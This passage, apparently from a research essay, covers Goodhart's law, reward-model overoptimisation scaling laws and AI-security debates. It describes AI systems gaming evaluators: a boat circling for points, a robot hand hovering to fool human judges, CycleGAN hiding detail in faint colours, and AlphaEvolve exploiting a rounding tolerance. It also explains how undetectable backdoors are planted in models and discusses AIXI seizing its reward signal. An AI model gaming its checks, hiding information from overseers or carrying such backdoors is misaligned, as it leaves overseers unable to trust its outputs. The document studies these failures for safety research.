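$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}\right).$$

With $\bar F(t) = 1/t^2$ and $c = 10$, the divergence is under 0.1 nats for $t = 1{,}000$ and under 0.0002 for $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. So the model can earn a huge average reward at almost no penalty by behaving as before nearly all the time and occasionally producing an output with an extremely high score. A light tail, such as $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, prevents this. The divergence then stays near $c$ however large $t$ is, because outputs become exponentially rarer as their rewards grow.

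The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger one's rewards looked roughly normal. They then used an automated attack to search for the texts with the highest rewards. If a model produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, it would move 13.35 nats from its original distribution and raise its average reward by less than 0.03, a very small gain for so large a change. The evidence suggests light tails, but it covers only two fairly small models, and the tests measured the tail of the whole reward, not of the error.

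### When large errors come with bad outcomes

Independence is the least plausible assumption in these theorems, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. It also failed in the ambulance search, where the plans with the largest errors were the worst for patients.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then drop the independence assumption. They first let the goal $G$ and the error be jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. When the measure $M$ exceeds a high threshold $m$,

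$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \;\approx\; \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\; m.$$

The numerator is also the covariance between the goal and the measure. So if all the variables are normally distributed, selecting on a measure that tracks the goal at the start will keep improving the goal, however strong the selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure fades to zero among the top scorers. A measure can help at first and harm later only if the assumption of normality fails.

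Their second model does so. In it, the goal is never negative, the errors have a heavy tail, and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is small. For high thresholds, the average goal is about $(\eta/m)^{b-1}$, where $\eta$ is the smallest possible error and $b$ now sets how quickly the tail thins out. Selection therefore drives the goal towards zero, its worst possible value. A lighter tail (a larger $b$) makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. So a designer can't conclude that a strong search is safe just from knowing that the evaluator's errors have a fairly light tail. The designer also needs to know what sort of plans the errors favour.

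### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this can happen into four kinds.

Regressional failure is the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this kind of failure unavoidable because no measure is exact, but it is also the easiest kind to correct for, by discounting high scores.

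Extremal failure occurs when the search reaches candidates unlike any in the data behind the measure. A straight line may fit the data well because the curve is nearly straight over the observed range, but be far off outside it. The world may also work differently outside that range. The ambulance search reached such a region when it found plans to delay logging calls. *Embedded Agency* calls extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be abrupt. Discounting the scores doesn't help much if nobody knows how wrong they are in the new region.

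In causal failure, somebody acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' test scores, which does nothing for their learning. Correctly understanding how the measure relates to the goal doesn't always prevent this failure. Wind speed is a good guide to where to build windmills, but many windmills in one place will slow the wind.

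Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own goals, who exploits the first party's use of the measure. If the city paid ambulance crews for short response times, some might press the "arrived" button two streets early. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes electricity markets that set prices by a known formula, where the energy company Enron legally raised prices by timing the maintenance of its plants and power lines.

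Several kinds of error can occur together. The ambulance search was extremal because it went beyond the old data, and causal because moving the clock's start changes the measured time without bringing an ambulance any sooner.

### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to fit a law describing this effect in language models. Each point on the curve needs many judgements, which would have been too expensive to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human judges. The gold model marked the better answer in each pair, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

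They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself towards answers that the proxy scores highly. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has an exact formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The gold reward, measured from the original model's average, fitted

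$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

Both curves rise, peak and then fall, while the proxy's score keeps rising. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

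The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Doubling $d$ means quadrupling the divergence, which takes a very large increase in $n$. If the peak were at $n = 100$, the formula would give 86% of the peak gain for a search over 10 answers, 74% for 10,000, and 22% for a million. The gain would fall to zero at about five million answers, well beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

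Reinforcement learning loses its gain much sooner than sampling does. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. The gain from reinforcement learning falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the value of $d$ at which it peaks. If both patterns hold, a training run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its entire gain by about step 2,700. A careless developer is far more likely to overshoot by a factor of 2.7 in training than by a factor of 50,000 in sampling.

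Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but the gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty worked much like stopping the training early, and didn't raise the gold reward at any given divergence.

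Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failure, as optimised answers become unlike the ones the proxy learned from. Regressional failure alone can't explain it, because normally distributed noise would slow the rise without reversing it. They didn't expect adversarial failure, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and they warned that the laws might break down for models that could. The gold model also only stands in for human judges, whose own mistakes would have added a further gap between the reward and what people want.

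### How far does more data push back the peak?

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train on human preferences directly, without a separate reward model. It also found that combining several reward models, or marking down answers on which they are uncertain, can soften the fall. But Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward grows roughly as

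$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\; K\}}.$$

Their proof treats each possible answer as having an independent, normally distributed reward. A model that has moved by $K$ nats can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The argument is nearly the same as the one for the upper limit on the optimizer's curse, because choosing the best of $n$ answers gives a $K$ of about $\ln n - 1$. The amount of data also limits the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no evidence about the rest. A model can therefore do no better than choose the best of the answers it has evidence about.

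Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of training data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000, and let each choose among up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so this test can't reliably separate the two logarithmic laws, although the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$. Returns diminish steeply under both. Under the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%.

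On this account, the safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the amount of preference data. A developer who makes the search ten times stronger would need several times as much data to match. If computing power grows faster than the supply of human judgements, more and more of the available search will lie past the point where further search improves results.

### Correcting the evaluator as the search goes on

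The evaluators in these experiments stay fixed while the search explores. Reddy M and Karmakar compared a fixed evaluator with one that receives corrections. In their smallest experiment, each task hides a short program made of four arithmetic steps, such as "add 1" or "square". The search must find a program that behaves the same way. The true reward is the share of eight test inputs on which a candidate gives the right output.

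The search was a simple hill climb. At each step, it made 16 variations of its current program and moved to the one with the highest score, for 250 steps on each of 40 tasks. Reddy M and Karmakar ran it against three evaluators:

| Evaluator | How it scores a program | Final true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | Runs the program on all eight inputs | 0.869 |
| Frozen | Predicts the reward from counts of the program's steps | 0.178 |
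| Corrected | Starts as the frozen one, but learns every 25 steps from running 25 programs the search has visited | 0.297 |

Against the frozen evaluator, the search got stuck within about 15 steps on programs that the evaluator overrated. The corrections allowed the search to progress again, and the reward was still rising at the end. But the corrected evaluator still performed far worse than the sound one, because it only counted steps, which gives little information about what a program does.

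The result held up only in part when Reddy M and Karmakar repeated the experiment with about ten billion possible programs and criteria set in advance. For the same kind of hill climb, correction made no difference (0.207 against 0.211 for the frozen evaluator). They traced this to a flaw in the search, which compared new programs with an outdated score for its current one. After they fixed the flaw, correction did better, by 0.282 to 0.211. It also did better, by 0.279 to 0.206, against a search that detected each correction and moved to programs the evaluator hadn't yet learned about.

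The larger experiment also gives reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable. In the small experiment, the results of best-of-$n$ selection with a learned evaluator peaked at around 512 candidates and fell sharply by 2,048. In the larger one, with ten billion programs, results levelled off with a weak evaluator and kept improving with a stronger one up to 4,096 candidates, the largest search tested. Even with the stronger evaluator, the search wasted a growing share of its effort, and at 4,096 candidates it achieved 59% of what it would have with a sound evaluator.

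Reddy M and Karmakar then trained a real language model with 1.5 billion parameters to write Python programs, using reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model. The reward model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.62. The share of tests that the programs passed rose to 0.62, then fell to 0.06 as the model settled on very short, useless programs. With corrections based on running a tenth of the programs, the final share was 0.40. It was 0.29 with the same number of corrections based on another language model's opinions, and 0.46 with real tests for every program. Each condition was run only once, and the reward models were deliberately weak, so the exact figures mean little, but the drop from 0.62 to 0.06 is unlikely to be due to chance.

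Reddy M and Karmakar found that a more capable evaluator's performance fell less when it had more options to choose from. They had two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge Python programs without running them. When Haiku chose between 2 programs, it obtained 84% of the reward that a perfect judge would have, and when it chose among 32, it obtained 73%. Sonnet went from 86% to 82%, a drop small enough to be chance.

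None of the programs in that comparison came from a model trying to fool the judge, but on 13% of the problems where programs differed in quality, at least one of the 32 was nearly worthless and still scored 0.8 or more from the weaker judge. When Reddy M and Karmakar asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would deceive the judge, it mostly wrote correct code. Ordinary variation produced programs that misled the judge more badly than the deliberate attempt did. A search would not necessarily pick the nearly worthless program on all of those 13% of problems, since a good program may score higher.

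### Loopholes that researchers found by accident

Most known cases of a search exploiting its evaluator come from researchers who were studying something else. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, many of them first-hand. Its editors picked striking cases, so the collection shows how varied the loopholes are but not how common such behaviour is.

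In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, players earn points for hitting targets along the course. Researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would track finishing the race. The trained agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players on average. The scoring rule caused no problem until the search found a place on the map where points were unlimited. Dharna and colleagues point out that the problem might never have appeared with a slightly different layout of targets, so designers can't judge a reward by reading it in isolation.

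A similar loophole appeared in a set of battles from the strategy game *StarCraft II*. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that recharge. The agents learned to damage a shield, let it recover and damage it again, since killing the enemy would have ended the rewards. After the designers closed this loophole, agents found a way to break the simulator.

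Using people as evaluators didn't solve the problem either. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by showing people short video clips and asking which looked closer to success. The judges saw only one camera angle and couldn't tell how far away anything was, so the hand learned to appear to hold the object by hovering between it and the camera. This required no concept of deception, since training rewarded whatever convinced the judges. Adding visual cues for depth fixed this case.

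CycleGAN, a program that converts images from one style to another, exploited a purely automatic check. Researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into street maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. A map leaves out most of what a photograph shows, so a faithful reconstruction should have been impossible. CycleGAN produced one by encoding the missing detail in the map as colour variations too faint for people to see. For example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof wasn't visible in the map but reappeared in the reconstructed photograph.

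Mathematicians meet the same problem even when their evaluator is a short program that looks exact. In 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tested AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, on dozens of mathematical problems. One problem asked for an arrangement of points in which certain distances are equal. Their checking program accepted distances that agreed to within a tiny rounding error, so AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of each other, making the differences too small to detect. They therefore wrote a stricter score for the problem of finding the largest sofa that can turn a corner in a corridor. It counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the turn, and with it AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

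## In what sense does an adversary demand as much as a utility maximiser?

An adversary choosing inputs and a maximiser choosing plans both look for the extreme of a function. A defence against either has to hold everywhere the search can reach, whereas a system for cooperative users mainly has to work on the inputs they tend to supply. For example, AlphaEvolve put its points almost on top of each other because that arrangement scored well, even though it was a false solution. Somebody trying to cheat the mathematicians would also have looked for a false solution that passed their check.

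### Errors that serve both

Take the ambulance scorer again, and suppose that the best plan that really helps patients has a predicted response time of 7.0 minutes. A vendor wants to sell the city a worthless dispatch system, and the council will buy anything with a prediction below 7.0. Let $R$ be the set of plans within reach, and let

$$B = \{x \in R : x \text{ is harmful and its prediction is below } 7.0\}.$$

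The vendor can cheat the council only if $B$ contains a plan. A search that returns the plan in $R$ with the lowest prediction goes wrong under exactly the same condition, because a harmful plan then has a lower prediction than every helpful one. If the city can make sure that $B$ is empty, it is safe from both the search and a dishonest vendor.

Whether the vendor demands only as much of the scorer as the search does depends on the council's rule. If the council buys any plan predicted to beat the current 9.0 minutes, the vendor can also use harmful plans with predictions between 7.0 and 9.0. The search would never return one of those, because a helpful plan has a better prediction than all of them. Under this rule, the vendor demands more of the scorer than the search does.

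Either way, the city needs a guarantee about every plan in reach, and a run of successful trials can't provide one. Yudkowsky makes this point in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a website of explanations of mathematics and AI safety. An ordinary engineer only has to find one design for a bridge that stays up. A security engineer has to find a design that defeats every attack its opponents can think of:

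$$\exists d:\ d \text{ works} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists d\ \forall a:\ d \text{ survives attack } a.$$

The extra "for every" makes security harder to achieve. It also makes success harder to recognise, because a design that has survived all attacks so far may fall to the next one.

According to Yudkowsky, anyone who predicts what a maximiser will do makes a similar claim about every alternative, namely that it scores lower. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data better would do science and make art. Both improve compression compared with doing nothing, but the AI could get far more reward by building a device that shows it an encrypted stream of zeros, which looks like random noise, and then reveals the key, which lets it compress the whole stream to almost nothing. This one counterexample is enough to refute Schmidhuber's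 prediction.

### A flaw in one input in a million

Suppose that a system fails on one input in a million, and nobody knows which. A million ordinary uses will meet the flaw once on average. The chance of meeting it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63.$$

An attacker who tries a million random inputs has the same 63% chance of finding the flaw, so random guessing is no faster than ordinary use. But once the attacker finds an input that triggers the flaw, they can reuse it at will, whereas an ordinary user gets one bad answer and moves on.

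Attackers seldom have to guess at random, though. Suppose one six-digit number triggers the flaw, and the system takes slightly longer to respond when more of the leading digits are right. The attacker can try the ten possible first digits, keep the one that gets the slowest response, and go on to the next digit.

| Who chooses the inputs | Number of tries | Chance of finding the flaw | What happens next |
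| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary users | 1,000,000 | 63% | About one failure in the next million uses |
| Attacker guessing at random | 1,000,000 | 63% | A failure whenever the attacker wants one |
| Attacker guided by response times | 60 at most | 100% | A failure whenever the attacker wants one |

In a more elaborate version from Yudkowsky, a builder locks a computer in a fortress and proves mathematically that its program only ever answers "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to a wrong one. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The program compares passwords one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with more correct characters at the start takes very slightly longer to reject. There are about $2 \times 10^{28}$ possible passwords of 20 lower-case letters, but an attacker who times the responses needs at most 520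 different guesses, each repeated enough times to average out network delays.

A search inside an AI system usually has better guidance than this, because the evaluator gives it a score for every candidate. If the search also has access to the evaluator's parameters, it can calculate which small changes to a candidate would raise the score most. How rarely a flaw appears in ordinary use is therefore very weak evidence of how long such a search would take to find it.

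### Are security and control the same problem?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that security problems and control problems are basically the same, though he had previously thought them largely unrelated. By control he meant keeping an AI system's behaviour in line with what its operators want. He expected most of the technical difficulties of control to appear first as security problems, when people attacked ordinary products, and he recommended describing them as security problems because that sounds less exotic.

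Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, hoped Christiano was wrong, because Dai thought control might be too hard if it required a system to behave well on inputs chosen by an adversary. Christiano answered that it depends on the adversary. A sufficiently clever one can always win, for example by breaking into the building, so he would settle for a system that withstands any adversary no smarter than the best AI the available computers could run. Systems with ordinary security flaws don't meet this standard, because an attacker can exploit those flaws without being smarter than the defender.

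Dai knew of two ways to secure a system and thought neither could meet this standard. One is to prove the system secure, but nobody knows how to state "no smarter than the best available AI" precisely enough to use it in a proof. The other is to try to find the flaws before the adversary does, but an adversary who is even slightly smarter than the designer will find some that the designer missed.

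Christiano's best hope was adversarial training, in which a "red team" of people or AI systems looks for inputs that make the system fail, and the developers train the system on those inputs. Dai objected that any red team finds only the kinds of flaw it is good at finding, and an AI with different abilities could find others. The red team also learns from a human judge what counts as a catastrophe, so it will overlook catastrophes that the judge wouldn't recognise.

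Christiano then proposed a weaker standard. A system should behave well, with high probability, on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. If $G$ is a way of generating inputs, $c$ is the most that an adversary can spend, and $\delta$ is a tolerable failure rate, the standard is roughly

$$\Pr_{x \sim G}[\text{the system fails on } x] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } G \text{ that costs at most } c \text{ to find and run}.$$

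Average-case performance concerns a single $G$, the mix of inputs in ordinary use, while worst-case performance concerns every possible $G$, including one that produces the same bad input every time. The compute counted for $G$ has to include the compute used to find it, because a program that prints a known bad input takes very little compute to run.

With the six-digit flaw, an attacker who can make 1,000 random guesses has a 0.1% chance of finding the number, so the system passes the standard if $\delta$ is 0.001. If response times leak information, the same attacker succeeds every time and the system fails, though the flaw is just as rare. Christiano therefore wanted to measure how hard bad inputs are to find instead of how common they are.

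Christiano hoped that designers could gradually make bad inputs harder to find. If each round of improvement doubled the work required, 20 rounds would multiply it by about a million. One idea was to split each input among copies of the model so that no copy reads all of it. Suppose a model fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If each copy handles one word and answers the other copies' questions about it, the attacker can't just send the phrase, and has to set up a situation in which the copies produce it themselves. Christiano later concluded that this method can't work on its own. Even if it did, it would only remove weaknesses that the model had picked up from its human teachers, and would leave any that the learning process had added.

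Another participant doubted that the two sets of problems were the same, because working out in detail what people value has no obvious counterpart in computer security. Christiano replied that any trouble caused by a gap between an AI's values and people's values will most likely appear first in a situation that an adversary has set up. But he conceded that this isn't much like today's security problems.

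### Flaws that attackers can't find

One commenter offered Christiano two counterexamples in which an AI could withstand every outside attack and still be unsafe. In the first, the AI fails only when its input contains a certain password. Outside attackers don't know the password, so their attacks never reveal the flaw, but the AI may know it. In the second, the AI fails when it sees a hash collision, which is a pair of different texts that a standard formula reduces to the same short code. Attackers may know that a collision would make this AI fail and still be unable to calculate one.

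Christiano later used a similar example against adversarial training. In it, a model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is very hard to factor. A red team could understand this model perfectly and still never make it misbehave in training. If somebody published the factors years later, the model would start to misbehave.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build something like these examples, although they sound contrived. In its hypothetical scenario, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a program for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the program's decision on any application by altering a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount. The company can then sell guaranteed approval to the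 bank's customers.

One of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The altered program looks for a valid signature hidden in the application's minor details, and changes its decision if it finds one. They prove that anyone who can only submit applications and read the decisions would need an infeasible amount of computing to find even one application on which the altered and original programs differ. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures.

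For certain simple kinds of neural network, they also built backdoors that stay hidden even from someone who has the training data and the whole network. The dishonest trainer runs the normal training program on the normal data and tampers only with its random numbers. For such networks, inspection therefore can't reliably distinguish a robust classifier from one the trainer can fool on every input.

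Detection is easier for a defender who only has to judge the system's current input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker picks a program, and an input is drawn at random as the trigger. The attacker then alters the program so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, while changing at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its answers. The defender receives either the original program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to tell which pair it is.

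The defender can look at the program's answers on a small random sample of other inputs and use them to predict its answer on this one. The sample has to be small so that it probably contains no altered answers. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the program's actual answer differs. With unlimited computing time, the best achievable chance of winning is

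$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that programs of this kind can label in every possible way. If the backdoor changes one answer in a million, this defence works for programs with $d$ far below a million. It offers no guarantee for large neural networks, which can memorise arbitrary labels for more inputs than that.

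Limited computing time makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for programs in general. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are an exception. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can check an input to a tree in about the time the tree takes to give one answer.

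### Usefulness without security

Most software is useful long before it is secure, because its developers fix whatever their users complain about. In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Pace (2019) argues that fixing one flaw and then relaxing makes sense only if nothing powerful is searching for similar flaws. Pace was partly answering Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who had said that competent designers could add new terms to an AI's objective when it behaved badly. Pace thinks this works for mistakes, but that by the time the owners of a hacked government computer notice a problem, the intruder is already inside and working against them.

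Suppose a system has 100 separate flaws, each affecting one input in 100 million, and its developers fix 99 of them. Ordinary users then meet 99% fewer failures. An attacker still needs only one flaw, though finding it by random guessing now takes about 100 times as many tries. If feedback guides the attacker towards the remaining flaw, the repairs may hardly slow the attack.

Pace's own example is a prison where inmates do office work. The guards start watching one office block, rewarding good work and punishing any plotting they see. The work in that block improves, but inmates who were planning a tunnel now dig it from the next block. Pace worries that research on understanding neural networks could have the same result. Reading part of a network's reasoning helps developers get useful work out of it, but any harmful reasoning may end up in a part they can't read.

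Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the guards' problem arises only if the prisoners want to escape. Developers face no opponent while they are trying to avoid building an AI that works against them. Shah still thought they would need very low failure rates. Nobody is trying to deceive a detector for dangerous models until it has failed, but a model it misses by chance may then behave as an adversary and be hard to remove.

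Rob Bensinger, of Yudkowsky's institute, thought that even this put too much weight on adversaries. As he understood Yudkowsky's view, the trouble comes from any search for extreme states and loopholes, and a hostile AI is one likely result of getting that search wrong. Shah doubted that real systems would search this way. He thought that an AI that ignored common sense in pursuit of a simple goal would fail at most tasks well before it became dangerous, and that one unsure of its goal would avoid extreme outcomes because they are good for very few goals.

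### Where the equivalence fails

Access is the largest practical difference between an outside attacker and an internal search. The attacker usually works through a public interface, pays for each attempt, knows little about the defences, and may lose the account after a few suspicious requests. A search inside the system can make millions of attempts without raising an alarm, gets a score every time, and may have read access to the evaluator itself. Rate limits and secrecy can be enough to stop the attacker but do nothing against the search, so in these respects a maximiser demands more robustness than an outside attacker does.

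In other ways, an attacker demands more robustness. A search can only exploit errors that raise the scores of candidates its generator proposes, while an attacker can exploit any error that causes harm. Attackers also choose their own methods and change them when a defence starts to work.

A maximiser also need not intend harm. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts to maximise its reward signal. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, imagined that its makers would control the signal and use it to teach the agent. But Nick Hay, one of Hutter's students, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from its makers. It would harm them only because they were in the way. If seizing the signal earned less reward than obeying, AIXI would be harmless without any guards. An attacker who wants to do damage can't be made harmless this way, which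 is partly why Yudkowsky would rather avoid building an opponent than try to contain one.

Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's article, distinguished two worries. In the first, developers optimise a system for some goal, get what they asked for, and regret it. In the second, they optimise for one goal and get a system that pursues a different one. He thought it sensible to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well. He found it much more speculative to assume that whenever training produces something impressive, the result may be a hostile superintelligence, and he didn't think the article had defended that assumption.

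Yudkowsky answered that systems usually end up with a different goal. Evolution selected people for having descendants but produced people who care about many other things. A capable system with the wrong goal might then pretend to have the right one, and the developers would face something like a codebreaker only at that point.

They also disagreed about priorities. Christiano wrote that people in ordinary security weigh the extra work against the damage from attacks. AI developers have other ways to fail. For example, a safety method that makes a system 100 times as expensive will probably go unused. Christiano therefore wanted to find workable methods first and adopt stricter security thinking later, and he guessed that the same order would have suited early cryptography. In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), he had already considered rare errors that might happen at the worst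 possible time. He doubted that developers could give up supervised learning (training on labelled examples) or soon understand it well enough to prevent such errors, which left the option of building systems that can survive a few of them.

### A model trained against its helper

The two kinds of search are most alike when developers train one AI model against the judgements of another. Suppose a helper model scores another model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A researcher attacking the helper could use the same algorithm to train a second model to produce answers that the helper scores highly. The attacker and the developer would run the same computation until the last step, when the attacker keeps only the high-scoring answers that are bad, which the developer hopes don't exist.

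In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI expected helpers to be exploitable by default. It therefore rated popular alignment methods (ways of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) by how likely the main model is to exploit its helper. The ratings are FAR AI's judgements, not measurements.

| Method | Main model's ability to exploit the helper | Main model's incentive to do so | Overall risk |
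| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because the helper's score is what training increases. Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone, for example by having two models debate in front of them. This may protect the judges from some tricks, but not from an answer that fools both them and their AI assistants.

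In imitation learning, the model is trained to copy examples of human behaviour, so it isn't rewarded for impressing a judge. It also can't become much better than the people it copies. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to overcome this limit. A model that imitates people answers harder questions by putting parts of them to copies of itself, and developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The copies have an incentive to avoid questions that would make them fail. But a model may be unusually good at identifying its own weaknesses, which is why FAR AI rated the ability to exploit them as high. One bad answer could also spread to every answer that depends on it.

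Auditing tools check a finished model without training it, so at first nothing pushes the model towards fooling them. That changes if developers respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and trying again, which they are likely to do with an expensive model. If they repeat this until a model passes, they are searching for models that pass, and some of those may have the kind of fault that the tool misses.

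A commenter argued that FAR AI had overstated the risk for reward models. Developers can keep collecting human judgements during training, so the reward model only has to be accurate about the answers the model is giving at the time. When the model starts to exploit an error, people see the bad answers, mark them down and correct the reward model. On this view, a fragile reward model requires more human labour but doesn't make the result unsafe, provided the people aren't fooled.

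A defender of the report agreed to some extent, but thought the work could grow enormously if people had to correct nearly every error individually. The programming experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar suggests both were partly right, since regular corrections to the reward model prevented much of the collapse but not all.

### Does training think back?

In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) rejects the comparison with computer security for the part of alignment that gives an AI good values. In security, a method that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers switch to whatever still works. But a training method that produces good values 99% of the time is close to a full solution, because the training algorithm, gradient descent, doesn't adapt to defeat it.

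Pope accepts that adversaries appear once people use the model. Some of ChatGPT's users try to jailbreak it and often succeed, but ChatGPT doesn't try to jailbreak itself by steering ordinary conversations towards forbidden topics. Pope also denies that good values require perfect robustness. Enough pain or exhaustion could make almost any decent person act badly, but they are decent because they try to avoid such situations. An AI that knew its weaknesses could also want to avoid inputs that exploit them, and Pope thinks developers could build such an AI far more easily than one that no input can corrupt.

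The 99% argument works for a method that developers use once. If they use it for 100 independent training runs, the chance of at least one failure is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. If they then choose among the models for a reason unrelated to the models' values, a chosen model still has a 1% chance of being bad, but that chance could be much higher if bad values happen to improve the score that developers use to choose.

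Pope also argues in his post that a misaligned AI that doesn't yet exist can't interfere with efforts to prevent it. In the discussion that followed, he granted that such an AI would be "thinking back" at its developers, but maintained that the laws governing training don't think back. He added that models trained on large amounts of text have become much better at inferring what a limited set of examples is meant to teach. A critic agreed that training isn't an adversary, and described it as a neutral search through possible programs for one that does well on the chosen data and measure of success. But the critic thought most choices of data and measure would produce an AI with the wrong aims, so developers need to think like security engineers when they choose.

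Another reply to Pope's side of the argument tries to avoid assuming a hostile search. A safety plan rests on assumptions, such as "the training data contains only good behaviour". An AI's basic task is to learn what is true, so the more capable it becomes, the more likely it is to discover that one of these assumptions is false. For example, developers might delete every description of some dangerous technique, and a capable model might infer the technique from the gap. This explains how a model could learn of a weakness, but for the weakness to do harm, the model must also have a goal that using it would serve, a user must ask the model to use it, or training must reward the result.

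In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares supports its case with parables and analogies instead of evidence. The objection has some force against comparisons with fortresses and prisons, but much less against the robot hand that learned to hover in front of the camera or the language model that learned to write short, useless programs. In both cases, ordinary training produced behaviour that exploited an evaluator's mistakes, without requiring an intelligent opponent.

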